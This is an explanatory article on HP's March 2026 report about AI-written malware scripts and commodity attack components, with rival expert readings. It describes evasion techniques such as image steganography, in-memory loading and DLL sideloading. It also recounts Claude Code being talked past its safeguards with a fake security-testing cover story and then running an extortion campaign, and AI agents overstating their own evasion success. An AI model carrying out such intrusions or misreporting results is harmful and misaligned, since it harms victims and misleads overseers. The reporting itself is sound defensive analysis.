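# HP's March 2026 report on "vibe-hacking": AI-written malware scripts and the defences they get past

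## What HP published and the terms needed to read it

HP, the American maker of computers and printers, sells security software to companies under the name HP Wolf Security. Every quarter its researchers publish a Threat Insights Report about the malware (software used to steal, spy or extort) they have seen on customers' PCs. The edition released on 3 March 2026 covers October to December 2025. Its main claim is that attackers now use generative AI and cheap ready-made parts to assemble campaigns quickly and without much care, and that these campaigns still get past company defences.

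In MSSP Alert's *Attackers Relying More on AI, Inexpensive Components in Campaigns, HP Says*, Alex Holland, principal threat researcher at HP Security Lab, said attackers put speed and low cost ahead of quality because their campaigns "are still reliably bypassing defenses".

HP highlighted three campaigns:

- A fake invoice in PDF form led victims to a compromised website, which gave them a malicious download and at once sent them on to Booking.com, and the scripts in that download looked to HP's researchers like the work of an AI coding assistant.
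- Several apparently unrelated attackers used different bait and different malware but the same scripts in between, a way of working that HP calls "flat-pack malware", as if the parts came in a box for home assembly.
- A counterfeit Microsoft Teams website offered an installer that put the real Teams program on the PC together with OysterLoader, a backdoor that gives attackers lasting access.

In *HP Wolf Security Report Finds Attackers More Industrious Than Ever*, a summary for the market research firm Keypoint Intelligence, Reutsky (2026) reports signs of AI only in the invoice campaign. The other two campaigns can be explained without AI. This is easy to miss because the headline claim combines AI and cheap components.

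### Where the data come from

The percentages and case studies come from one product, HP Sure Click. It opens attachments, downloads and web pages in small virtual machines, which are sealed computers simulated in software, so malware that a user opens can run without doing damage. HP's software records what the malware does. In the June edition that followed, HP Wolf Security (2026) credits the series to customers who opt to share this telemetry, the data that security software sends back from their machines. HP's researchers sort the alerts, study the campaigns they consider significant and write up the ones they find notable.

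This data excludes emails that a filter discarded, because they never reached a PC where Sure Click could open them. It also excludes attacks on companies that don't use Sure Click and on customers who don't share their telemetry. HP describes the remaining threats as ones that have evaded detection tools and reached the "endpoint", the industry's word for a PC or other device that somebody works on.

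Reutsky reports that 58% of the threats Sure Click caught in the last quarter of 2025 came by email and 23% through web browser downloads. Scripts and executable programs made up 38% of the threats, up eight percentage points from the previous quarter. But one share can rise because another falls, and archives, such as ZIP files, dropped nine points over the same three months. These percentages don't show how many attacks there were or how many used AI. Neither does the report's best-known figure, that at least 14% of the email threats had slipped past a scanner, since it covers email threats of every kind. The campaigns described in the report are good evidence that attackers use certain methods, but because the researchers chose which ones to include, they are poor evidence of how often attackers use those methods.

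HP also sells Sure Click. On its page for the business version, HP tells buyers that malware which routinely evades detection "is becoming the norm" and invites them to contact its experts. The web page for HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (January 2025) ends with an offer of a free live demonstration of a related product. Holland, an HP employee, is recommending the kind of product HP makes when he advises organisations to isolate untrustworthy files and links.

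This is normal in the security industry, where much of what the public learns about attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. It is probably not a reason to doubt that the malware existed or behaved as HP describes, because HP's researchers regularly publish technical traces of the attacks they analyse, which other defenders can look for in their own records. The commercial interest is more of a reason to question the inference that companies need isolation because these attacks got past detection. A sample made up of attacks that got past detection will always seem to support that inference.

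### An infection chain and the defences along it

Suppose Maria, who keeps the books for a small building firm, receives an email about an unpaid bill. The attached PDF shows a blurred invoice and a button. When she clicks the button, a web page opens and a file downloads. The file has a document's icon but is really a script, a short list of instructions for Windows to carry out. Once opened, it fetches a second script from the internet, which starts a small program called a loader. The loader then runs a password stealer in the computer's memory. Maria sees at most an invoice that won't display properly, and by the evening a stranger has the login for the firm's bank account.

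Security researchers call the whole sequence, from Maria's first click to the running malware, the infection chain. The email, the PDF and the web page are the lure, because they persuade her to act. The password stealer is the payload, the part that does the harm. Another common payload is the remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the PC from a distance. The intermediate stage is everything between the lure and the payload, in this case the two scripts and the loader.

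In the real invoice campaign, HP's researchers attribute that middle part to AI, meaning the scripts that carried the malware onto the machine. The payloads were existing malware, Formbook and XWorm, which steal browser passwords and give attackers remote control. XWorm had already appeared in the January 2025 edition of HP Wolf Security's report, in a campaign that HP's researchers thought bore the "hallmarks of GenAI".

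Maria's firm could have stopped the attack at several points. An email gateway scanner, which inspects messages before they reach the inbox, might have blocked hers, though a PDF that contains only a link has little for the scanner to flag. Security software on her PC might have recognised the script or detected that it was behaving like malware. Both are forms of detection, which works by telling bad files from good ones and fails when a bad file looks harmless. Isolation software such as Sure Click would have opened Maria's file in a sealed environment whether or not it seemed suspicious. The password stealer would have run there, cut off from her real files and passwords.

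### From vibe coding to vibe-hacking

The term "vibe-hacking" comes from "vibe coding", which began as a joke among programmers. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X to describe a new way of making software. He told an AI model what he wanted, accepted whatever it produced, pasted error messages back in until they went away, and did not read the code. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

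Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, treats Karpathy's phrase "forget that the code even exists" as central to the idea. When a programmer has a model write everything but then reviews the result, Fowler calls it agentic programming. Few people kept to the distinction. Willison (2025) was already complaining in March of that year, about six weeks after Karpathy's post, that people were applying "vibe coding" to any code written with AI help. In ordinary use, "vibe coding" now means describing the software to a model and using the code that comes back, often with little review.

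HP's researchers use "vibe coding" in that loose sense. MSSP Alert quotes the March report as describing activity with "'vibe coding' traits, such as template-like scripts and verbose comments". Such traits may indicate that a model wrote a script, but they can't show whether the attacker sent it out without reading it, which would make it vibe coding in Karpathy's sense. HP uses "vibe-hacking" to mean loose vibe coding applied to crime, where attackers have AI generate the scripts that deliver malware. The June edition returned to the plainer wording, with HP Wolf Security calling a set of emoji-filled password-stealing scripts "likely vibe-coded".

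The phrase already had another meaning. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined vibe hacking in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) as the use of coding agents to carry out operations on victims' networks, and credited the expression to security researchers. Its example was a data extortion operation, tracked as GTG-2002, that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

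The criminal behind it used Claude Code, a tool that takes instructions in ordinary language and then writes and runs code. Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to connect to company networks from outside, looking for vulnerable ones. During the break-ins, it harvested passwords and gave live help with moving from one system to the next. To get past antivirus software, it produced altered versions of the attacker's tools. It extracted and sorted the stolen data, which included patient information and bank details, analysed the victims' finances to work out what each might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The attacker threatened to publish the data rather than locking the victims' files, and the notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. According to a shorter account of the case by Anthropic (2025), some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned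 the accounts and began work on an automated screening tool for this kind of activity.

The attacker still contributed a lot, giving Claude Code a standing file of instructions with preferred methods, rules for ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and that Claude Code made both strategic and tactical decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take. Outsiders can't easily check how much Claude Code decided, because the examples Anthropic published are simulations. The simulated instruction file includes a seven-step method for each new network, which suggests that the attacker was a skilled hacker. But even on a cautious reading, an AI system was used throughout the intrusion.

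The campaign HP describes is an AI-assisted attack, in which people use AI for some part of the work. A model may have written a script beforehand, but AI had no role once the attack began, and the script ran just as it would have if a person had written it. Anthropic's case is much closer to an agentic attack, in which an AI system itself carries out a series of steps with little human direction.

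Anthropic and HP also had different evidence. Anthropic runs the service the criminal used, so it could investigate the accounts and what Claude had done for the criminal. HP had the finished scripts and inferred their origin from their style. Reutsky notes a rival explanation, that the attackers bought the script with the comments already in it as instructions for the operator.

Anthropic's August report also describes a case closer to HP's. A seller who apparently could not have built working ransomware alone used Claude to help develop it, then offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic called this "no-code malware" and used "vibe hacking" only for the extortion operation, so what HP found would not count as vibe hacking in Anthropic's terms.

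### How the finding grew in the retelling

In August 2025 Anthropic used "vibe-hacking" to mean intrusions run by AI agents. In HP's March 2026 report, it means that somebody opened a bad download whose script a model had probably written. Sure Click contained the threats HP counts, so the criminals did not get into those PCs. A reader who knew only the earlier meaning could reasonably have concluded that HP had caught AI agents breaking into ordinary companies, and some of the coverage encouraged this. TechRadar's *Hackers are turning to easy, fast AI solutions to roll out attacks* opens with criminals "vibe-hacking" their way into enterprise environments. MSSP Alert begins by saying that attackers use AI to "build and run" campaigns, but the evidence it relates from HP is about building. Its example of AI at work during an attack, malware that changes its behaviour while it runs, comes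 from a Google report of November 2025.

ITPro's *DIY hackers are turning to ‘flat-pack’ malware components to speed up attacks* makes a smaller error. It says attackers used AI to create the fake invoice that serves as the lure, rather than the intermediate stage. SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site that covered the report the day after its release, correctly places AI use in the infection scripts and adds that the technique relies on automation rather than novel exploitation.

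Holland told MSSP Alert that attackers had mostly used AI for simple jobs such as phishing emails and fake websites, but had recently begun using it for harder ones, such as writing the scripts that download and install payloads and helping to find vulnerabilities in code. He expected them to rely on it more heavily throughout an attack in future, which is a forecast about AI-assisted crime and not a description of the invoice campaign.

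## The three campaigns step by step

### The fake invoice and the detour to Booking.com

The fake invoice links to someone else's website, which the attackers had already broken into. Many company web filters block sites based on their reputation, so they are less likely to block a site with a few years of legitimate use than a newly registered one.

Once the download starts, the victim's browser is redirected to Booking.com. HP's researchers, quoted by MSSP Alert, call this a "simple but effective technique", because victims assume that the familiar travel site supplied the file. The redirect is meant to lower the victim's suspicion and has no effect on security software. A bill that leads to a hotel-booking site is plausible enough to anyone who handles travel expenses.

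The web page alone normally couldn't infect the PC, though Reutsky makes it sound as if it did by writing that this "drive-thru" visit "was enough". A script in the downloads folder does nothing until somebody opens it, and the redirect makes people more likely to do so.

The attackers wrote the downloaded file in JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. JavaScript has little access to the rest of the computer when it runs in a browser, but Windows will also run a JavaScript file that a user opens directly, and the script can then do almost anything the user can. This script is a downloader that only fetches the next piece, so it contains none of the malware that antivirus software would look for.

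The next piece is a script for PowerShell, Microsoft's tool for automating the administration of Windows. PowerShell comes with Windows and IT departments use it every day, so a company can't easily ban it. Criminals usually obfuscate their PowerShell scripts, scrambling the names and text so that scanners and analysts can't readily tell what the code does. Reutsky reports that this script was not obfuscated and had a great many comments, the notes in ordinary language that programmers leave to explain their code. This style made HP's researchers suspect AI, though someone selling the script might have written the comments for buyers.

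Anyone can read the PowerShell script, so it should be the easiest part of the chain to catch, but only security software on the PC is well placed to inspect it. An email scanner checks only the PDF, and the script runs after the victim has opened the download. The campaign reached people's PCs, but that is little evidence that antivirus software would have missed the script.

The attackers appear to have bought the rest of the chain. Reutsky mentions a loader and a dropper (a program that unpacks and installs other malware) that appeared in several campaigns, and takes them as a sign of a commercial toolkit. Both use .NET, Microsoft's software development platform, and install Formbook or XWorm, which steal passwords and cookies. Cookies are small files that keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief with the right one may not need the password.

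The PowerShell script, which a model may have written, helped deliver two common malware families, XWorm and FormBook. VMRay, which makes malware-analysis software, ranks them first and second in its list of the most relevant malware families of late 2025, and describes the families on the list as "not novel threats".

### Flat-pack malware

Reutsky counts four campaigns in HP's report, probably because the flat-pack example is really two.

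In one campaign, the victim receives an email attachment with a double file extension. Its name appears to end in ".docx", like a Word document, because Windows hides the second extension by default. Opening the attachment starts an obfuscated script, the first step in a chain that ends with DarkCloud, a password stealer. DarkCloud's operators communicate with it through the messaging service Telegram, so a company's network monitoring can miss the traffic because it looks like ordinary chat.

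The other campaign targeted organisations in Latin America. Its attachment was an SVG file, an image format written as text instructions, which a browser opens much like a web page. The file displayed a convincing imitation of a page from Bancolombia, a leading Colombian bank, which persuaded the victim to unpack a password-protected archive and run what was inside. The attacker has to make sure the victim has the password, but a scanner without it can't read the archive's contents. The final payload was AsyncRAT, a remote access trojan.

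HP Wolf Security's December 2025 report describes a similar lure from the previous quarter, when a large campaign used SVG attachments to impersonate the Colombian Public Prosecutor's Office. The tools behind that campaign were different. The same people may have changed their tools, or criminals may copy or sell each other's lures as readily as their code.

The DarkCloud and AsyncRAT campaigns were identical between the lure and the payload. In both, a script downloaded a picture from archive.org, the site of the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library to which anyone can upload files. The picture file contained a hidden .NET loader, which PowerShell extracted and ran directly in the computer's memory, a method called reflective loading. The loader then brought in the payload.

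Hiding data in a picture is a form of steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. A digital picture is a long list of numbers that give the colours of its dots. Arctic Wolf's *Brazilian Caminho Loader Employs LSB Steganography and Fileless Execution* gives the example of changing the colour of every hundredth dot so that each stands for a letter. The picture still looks like a picture, but someone who knows the scheme can read the message. A program takes up far more room than a message, which may be why the pictures Arctic Wolf collected were large, between 3 and 11 megabytes.

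The picture gets the code past the company's web filter. BetaNews' *Perilous as a picture* explains that filters that rely on reputation let it through because it is a harmless type of file from a well-known site. Blocking the Internet Archive would stop this, but it would also inconvenience everybody who uses the site for something else. The attacker also runs the loader in memory without saving it as a file, which avoids antivirus scans of files saved to disk. Software that monitors behaviour has a better chance of catching the attack, because office workers' PCs rarely need to extract a program from a photograph.

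None of this was new at the end of 2025. HP's *Hiding in Plain Site* (2025), the press release for the January 2025 edition, warned of code in website images and of "malware-by-numbers kits", an earlier name for much the same idea. BetaNews's coverage of that edition mentions both archive.org and a loader that several attackers shared. HP's customers weren't the only ones to encounter it. The email security company Cofense studied campaigns that hid malware in images and found that archive.org hosted 23% of the images and that most of the campaigns used a .NET loader.

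### Why a shared middle points to a supplier

HP's researchers concluded that different people carried out the attacks, even though the same scripts appeared in them. The lures, the payloads and some of the targets differed, and the shared scripts are the sort of thing criminals can buy. According to MSSP Alert, the attackers had bought most of their components on hacking forums and had to make only small changes, such as adding the address of their own payload.

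This isn't proof, because one group could run two campaigns with different malware, and criminals steal code from each other. But a single group's campaigns would probably share other things, such as the servers their malware connects to. ITPro also says HP observed several unrelated groups using the same building blocks.

Arctic Wolf, a security company, gives more detailed evidence for a supplier. It studied 71 samples of a loader that it named Caminho, Portuguese for "path", after a word in the code. Caminho had been in use since at least March 2025, and from June its operators hid it in pictures, many on archive.org. Whoever starts the loader gives it a web address, and it downloads and runs whatever malware is there. Arctic Wolf saw it deliver XWorm, the remote access trojan Remcos and a password stealer called Katz Stealer. The same picture of outer space appeared in at least four campaigns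 that used malicious documents and in many infections that began with JavaScript. Arctic Wolf confirmed victims in Brazil, South Africa, Ukraine and Poland.

A single busy gang with varied interests could account for most of that. The most persuasive sign that Caminho has customers is that it checks whether a payload suits the machine's type of Windows before running it, and has instructions for handling a faulty one. Such a check is of little use to criminals who control the whole chain and know what it will deliver, but it guards against customers' mistakes. Arctic Wolf concluded that Caminho is a "loader-as-a-service", a delivery system that its operators let other criminals use for a fee.

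Somebody was selling Caminho, a middle stage of this kind, in the months before HP's data begin, but it is unknown whether the attackers in HP's report were customers. Arctic Wolf does not connect Caminho with HP's campaigns, and neither Reutsky nor MSSP Alert names a supplier for them.

TrendAI's *Inside SHADOW-WATER-084* describes a similar business. The company's researchers took apart three programs that seemed unrelated: a spirit level, a card game and a simulator of the grid patterns that mathematicians call cellular automata. All three worked, at least for long enough to fool someone who tried them. Each also carried malicious code stored as the pixels of an image, and each passed control to a version of the same loader. The loader had 42 settings, which turned on different features in each version, as you would expect in a product built for many buyers. Every version could also show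 the victim a fake error message, but that feature was off in all three.

TrendAI writes that "the loader is the product and the malware is the customer choice," yet it also attributes all three programs to a single operation. Shared parts are good evidence of a common supplier, but much weaker evidence of how many attackers use that supplier. This also applies to the attackers HP calls "unrelated."

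Other companies' data suggest that the trade is routine. Kulkarni's *VMDetector-Based Loader Abuses Steganography to Deliver Infostealers* describes another loader hidden inside images, which delivers Remcos, FormBook and several other malware families. Criminals often don't need to pay for the payload. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks online threats, found that AsyncRAT and QuasarRAT were the leading remote access trojans in 2025 and that the use of open-source or cracked (pirated) malware was widespread. AsyncRAT is open source, so anybody can download its code and adapt it.

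AsyncRAT still led in the first half of 2026, when Recorded Future (2026) received more distinct AsyncRAT files than files of any other malware family. A criminal can make a new variant of this free program with a trivial change, so the count could reflect the work of many people or a few very active ones, and it doesn't measure how many people AsyncRAT harmed.

Flat-pack malware matters to the argument about AI because it gives criminals another way to work quickly and cheaply. They can buy a working middle stage on a forum and download the payload for free, without using a model to write anything.

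### The fake Teams installer

The Teams campaign starts with a web search, so it doesn't need email. Someone looking for Microsoft Teams types the name into a search engine and clicks on one of the first results. Reutsky reports that executable programs were the type of malicious file that Sure Click stopped most often in the quarter, and that most of them came from web downloads.

Hackread's *Fake Teams Installers Dropping Oyster Backdoor (aka Broomstick)* explains how attackers get a fake page into that position. They can manipulate the search engine's ranking (SEO poisoning) or pay for an advert (malvertising). Neither method involves an email, so the email gateway scanner has nothing to inspect.

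The attackers included the real Teams in the installer, which was a sensible precaution because an employee whose new program fails to open may call the IT department. The installer also put three files on the PC: a genuine program from the video editor CapCut, a doctored library file, and a file named "configs.pdf" that was not a PDF.

The attackers combined these files using a technique called DLL sideloading. Windows programs load some of their code from separate files called dynamic-link libraries, or DLLs, which they look up by name. Windows often searches the program's own folder first. If an attacker has put a modified library there under the right name, the legitimate program loads it and runs the attacker's code.

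The trick exploits digital signatures, which let Windows and security tools confirm who made a program and that nobody has altered it since. The attackers hadn't altered the CapCut program, so its signature was still valid, and a security tool that trusts signed programs would identify it as a well-known video editor. But the signature didn't cover the doctored library, which opened the fake PDF and unpacked OysterLoader from it. Because the attack was split across several files, a scanner checking any one of them would examine only part of it.

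Sideloading is common, though most malware doesn't use it. AhnLab's *March 2026 Infostealer Trend Report* (2026) found it in about 17.4% of the Windows password-stealing malware samples that the South Korean company collected that month. The rest were ordinary executable programs. Sideloading can be very effective. The campaign that impersonated the Colombian prosecutors used it to install PureRAT, a remote access tool sold in underground markets, and HP found that antivirus tools detected on average only 4% of the related files, according to SecurityBrief UK. HP had singled out that campaign as notable, so 4% is unlikely to be typical.

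The Teams disguise was at least eighteen months old by the end of 2025. Rapid7 (2024), another security company, described fake Teams websites in June 2024, including one whose address misspelled "Microsoft". The installer from that site carried a digital signature in the name of Shanxi Yanghua HOME Furnishings Ltd, an unlikely publisher of Microsoft software. Hackread names two other obscure firms whose certificates criminals used to sign later installers. A genuine CapCut program is much better cover than a furniture company's certificate, so the attackers seem to have improved in this respect.

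Oyster is another name for the same backdoor. Blackpoint Cyber's *Malicious Teams Installers Drop Oyster Malware* calls it a commodity and describes an earlier version of the campaign, in which a standard Windows program loaded the malicious library. In the quarter that HP's data cover, ThaiCERT's *Fake Microsoft Teams and Google Meet Download Pages Distribute Oyster Backdoor Malware* (2025) warned of attacks on financial organisations. The fake installers in those attacks imitated programs including Google Meet and two tools popular with IT staff, PuTTY and WinSCP. An administrator who installs a fake copy of either tool may give attackers far more access than an ordinary employee could.

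OysterLoader may be the most dangerous payload for a company. Reutsky notes that it often precedes ransomware. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Spread Oyster Malware Through Fake Microsoft Teams Installer* traces it to mid-2023 and reports a link to the Rhysida ransomware operation. The attackers needed patience, a convincing website and probably an advertising budget, but nobody has reported that they needed AI.

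### Where HP saw signs of AI

MSSP Alert, like Reutsky, connects AI only with the invoice campaign. Reutsky describes the telltale style in the PowerShell script, while MSSP Alert refers to indications that AI helped with the "loader", a word some writers use loosely for any script that brings in the next stage. HP's researchers also write that they are "seeing more activity" with the same traits. They may well have other examples, but readers can examine only the invoice campaign.

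| Campaign | Lure | Middle stage | Payload | Signs of AI reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice | PDF with a link to a hijacked website, then a redirect to Booking.com | JavaScript downloader, commented PowerShell script, shared .NET loader | Formbook or XWorm | Yes, in the scripts |
| Flat-pack, first version | Email attachment that looks like a Word document | Code hidden in an archive.org image, run in memory | DarkCloud | None |
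| Flat-pack, second version | SVG file imitating a Bancolombia page | The same as in the first version | AsyncRAT | None |
| Fake Teams installer | Counterfeit download site, promoted through search results and adverts | Signed CapCut program, doctored DLL, fake PDF | OysterLoader | None |

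## Four readings of the report

People disagree about how much AI had to do with the malware in HP's report and what companies should do next, more than about what the malware did. There are at least three views besides HP's. Most of the people who hold them were writing about AI and cybercrime in general, not replying to HP, so applying their views to the invoice, flat-pack and Teams campaigns takes some inference.

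### HP: fast, cheap and good enough

Holland explains the attackers' choices with the project manager's triangle of speed, quality and cost, in which you often have to sacrifice one. He told reporters that many attackers sacrifice quality. A heavily commented script and a recycled archive.org trick are careless work, but they may still get a criminal onto enough PCs. When simple tactics are good enough, Holland told MSSP Alert, attackers "don't have much incentive to improve the quality of their malware".

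In this account, attackers use AI to save labour. ITPro quotes Holland as saying that they are "not using AI to raise the bar" but to move faster with less effort. Keypoint Intelligence interpreted HP's findings in much the same way, concluding that attackers have become more efficient but not much more sophisticated.

Ian Pratt, HP's global head of security for personal systems, concludes that defences based on detection "can't keep up" and that companies should contain risky activities instead of trying to spot every variant. Defenders usually need time to recognise new malware, because somebody has to notice it, analyse it and update the tools that look for it. If attackers can generate and repackage malware in minutes, they may have moved on to another version by then.

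ITPro takes this to mean warning staff about untrusted attachments and unknown links, but HP means isolation of the kind that Sure Click provides.

The argument is strongest as a point about effort. Each new variant takes the attacker almost no effort but makes some work for the people who maintain detection tools. Isolation takes about the same effort whether there is one variant or a thousand. Holland is less absolute than Pratt, and calls detection an important part of security that needs support from tools that don't depend on it. He also expects attackers to put some of the effort they save into lures tailored to their victims, so more people would click.

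### Familiar attacks, only faster

Sophos, a British security company, agrees with HP that attacks have become faster but draws a different lesson. In *AI Security 2026* (2026), its chief technology officer, John Peterson, writes that attackers still have to get into a network, move around inside it and take the data out through channels that defenders can watch.

Peterson's main example is an attacker whom Sophos found in May 2026 developing malware inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents wrote the malware and tested it against security products, including Sophos's own, on separate virtual machines. In days, they produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways of evading detection, which would have taken a person weeks. The agents claimed in their notes that they had almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos's analysts thought the evidence fell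 short of that. The same attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware. Peterson grants that the techniques were old, but he cares about how much faster the attacker could develop and test them.

Sophos had been more dismissive a few months earlier. MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of a major change in attackers' behaviour due to AI. Shier, speaking for Sophos, said AI was "adding scale and noise but not yet replacing attackers" and recommended strong identity protection, reliable telemetry and a quick response. By the summer, Sophos had observed a criminal using AI agents, but its advice had hardly changed.

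Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes a similar argument with more alarm. In November 2026 he warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). In a speech covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he blamed many serious incidents on a lack of basic security measures. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the attacks aren't new, existing precautions still work, provided that companies take them before the faster attackers arrive.

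Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl offer an economic explanation in *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Security is so poor around the world that criminals have a practically unlimited supply of victims, so they stick with what works and innovate only when profits fall. "They resemble badly run tech startups as opposed to research labs," Lyne and MacColl write. When the Cl0p ransomware group used a single software flaw to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims, it seems to have had trouble managing them all.

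This is close to Holland's "good enough" but makes the extra speed look less important. A gang that already has more victims than it can handle gains little from a tool that finds more. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to help criminals more after the break-in, when they have to search a mass of stolen files for something worth a ransom.

Pratt thinks faster attackers defeat detection, while Sophos, which sells detection and response, thinks defenders have to detect and respond faster. HP and Sophos each recommend what they sell. The NCSC and RUSI don't sell these products, which is a reason to give more weight to what they say about the basics.

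### AI as a source of new ability

Other researchers think Holland's remark about not raising the bar describes only the low end of cybercrime. HP's data are well suited to showing that end, because Sure Click covers the files and web pages that employees open, which is how mass-market malware like XWorm arrives. An attacker who breaks in through a company's firewall or logs in with a stolen password need not open anything on a protected PC.

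The case for this view starts with the point that doing a job faster can make it feasible. A lone criminal probably won't attempt a job that would take him a year, but he might if AI cuts it to a week. *Security after signatures*, by Darktrace, another security company, describes a campaign against Mexican government bodies in which one operator used commercial AI services to write exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), scout targets and process large volumes of data. Darktrace calls AI an "attack multiplier" in this case.

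Sophos puts what appears to be the same campaign at the lowest level of its scale of AI involvement, because a person used AI to generate scripts and then deployed them himself. Both descriptions can be right, since AI may have only produced material for a human attacker, and that attacker may still have done what normally takes several people. The ransomware seller in Anthropic's August 2025 report is a clearer example, since he apparently couldn't have built his product without Claude.

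ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, says in *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* that attackers are moving beyond using AI to work faster and are using AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google's researchers had said much the same in November 2025. People who hold this view also point to VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent built in six days.

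They can also point to what the best models do in tests. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it did so because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a practice network in which the designers had planted no flaw for them to find.

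Only a week before, the NCSC had said that the AI attack tools then in use gave typical attackers no new capability, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one is about attacks that companies are reporting and the other is about the most capable models under test conditions. How reassuring the earlier statement is depends on how soon criminals get models like those tested. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned in June that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. HP's data end in December 2025, so "not raising the bar" could have been true of those attackers but be out of date now.

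### AI as a label for ordinary crime

Some security researchers have a more basic objection, that companies attribute ordinary crime to AI on very little evidence. Their best precedent is a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management.

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. Their subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", describes the attacks themselves as AI-driven. Two of the four authors were at MIT and two at Safe Security, a security company.

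The paper lists eight groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks down to FunkSec with 74, and their totals add up to exactly 2,272. So the figure includes every recorded attack by any group that the authors classed as using AI, whatever AI contributed to that attack.

One of the eight is BlackBasta, with 155 attacks. Its members used AI. Lyne and MacColl mention leaked chats in which members discussed ChatGPT for phishing, fixing code and checking stolen email addresses. But using AI for some tasks doesn't make all 155 attacks AI-driven.

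The evidence for other groups was thinner. The source cited for Akira, with 314 attacks, is a web page whose title is a prediction of AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. Siegel and colleagues also describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered. Their examples of malware that shows what AI can do include AsyncRAT, the free trojan from the Bancolombia campaign that HP described.

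Others still repeated the number. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups, calling the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said the paper claimed without any evidence that almost every major ransomware group was using AI, and that this was untrue of groups he monitored. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop WannaCry, said he laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methodology.

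By early November 2025 MIT Sloan had taken the paper off its website. News reports said the school had withdrawn or retracted it, but the school said only that it was "being updated" after recent reviews. *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, Church's article about the research for the school, now carries an editor's note to the same effect and no longer gives the 80% figure. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it and that companies can prepare. These points are very different from the subtitle's claim. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board.

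Beaumont and Hutchins were not talking about HP, whose claim is much more careful. HP's researchers point to a particular script, say what made them suspicious, and don't put a percentage on AI-driven attacks. But a reader can make the same kind of mistake by concluding that a campaign was AI-powered because a model may have written one of its scripts.

Sophos reasonably answers the sceptics that AI help usually leaves no trace, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove. It could prove the case from May only because its analysts could examine a device that held the attacker's development tools. Missing evidence therefore doesn't prove that AI was absent, but this argument doesn't help anyone decide whether AI wrote a given script. Security companies also make mistakes about AI malware. In August 2025 ESET announced that it had discovered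 the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which later turned out to be most likely an academic prototype.

### Where they agree and what divides them

HP, Sophos, the NCSC and RUSI agree that criminals use AI, that it speeds up at least part of their work and that basic attacks still succeed. Even the NCSC's response to its "step change" is to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch them faster, which is standard advice. The disagreements come down to four questions:

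1. **Did AI write the scripts?** HP infers it from their style. The critics of the MIT paper would want to know how HP ruled out a human author.
2. **Does AI make attackers only faster, or also more capable?** Holland, Peterson, and Lyne and MacColl mostly say faster. Darktrace and ISACA say both.
3. **Do AI-assisted attacks get past defences more often?** Pratt's argument needs this to be true, or to become true soon. It isn't enough that some attacks get through, because some always have.
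4. **Is isolation or better detection the answer?** HP prefers to contain files without having to judge them. Sophos would watch for what attackers do once they are inside, and the NCSC would begin with the neglected basics.

A reader can accept HP's diagnosis but reject its remedy, isolation. Even if attackers are trading quality for speed and lower cost, it follows that detection will fail only if detection depends on recognising each variant, and software that watches behaviour is meant to avoid that. Isolation also has to cover the way attackers get in, and opening attachments in a sealed environment doesn't stop an employee from reading out a password over the phone. Sophos cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which email phishing accounted for 6% of initial infections and voice phishing, where the attacker phones the victim, for 11%.

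A reader can also reject HP's account of AI-written malware and still accept its advice to isolate threats. HP was recommending isolation before the March report, for reasons unrelated to AI. In Industry Analysts' *HP Wolf Security research shows attackers chaining living-off-the-land techniques*, which covers the spring of 2025, HP advises containment because even the best detection misses some threats. Pratt repeated the advice that December in Digital IT News' *HP Wolf Security Reports Animated Lures Trick Users Into Malware Infections*, this time because attackers were imitating trusted brands and abusing legitimate websites. Those reasons would still hold if a person had written every line of the invoice campaign's PowerShell script.

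## Did AI write the scripts?

HP's researchers had only the finished PowerShell script from the invoice campaign, so they had to judge from its style whether a model wrote it. Reutsky lists the signs: a clean structure, long explanatory comments, a template-like layout that an operator could easily adapt, and no obfuscation.

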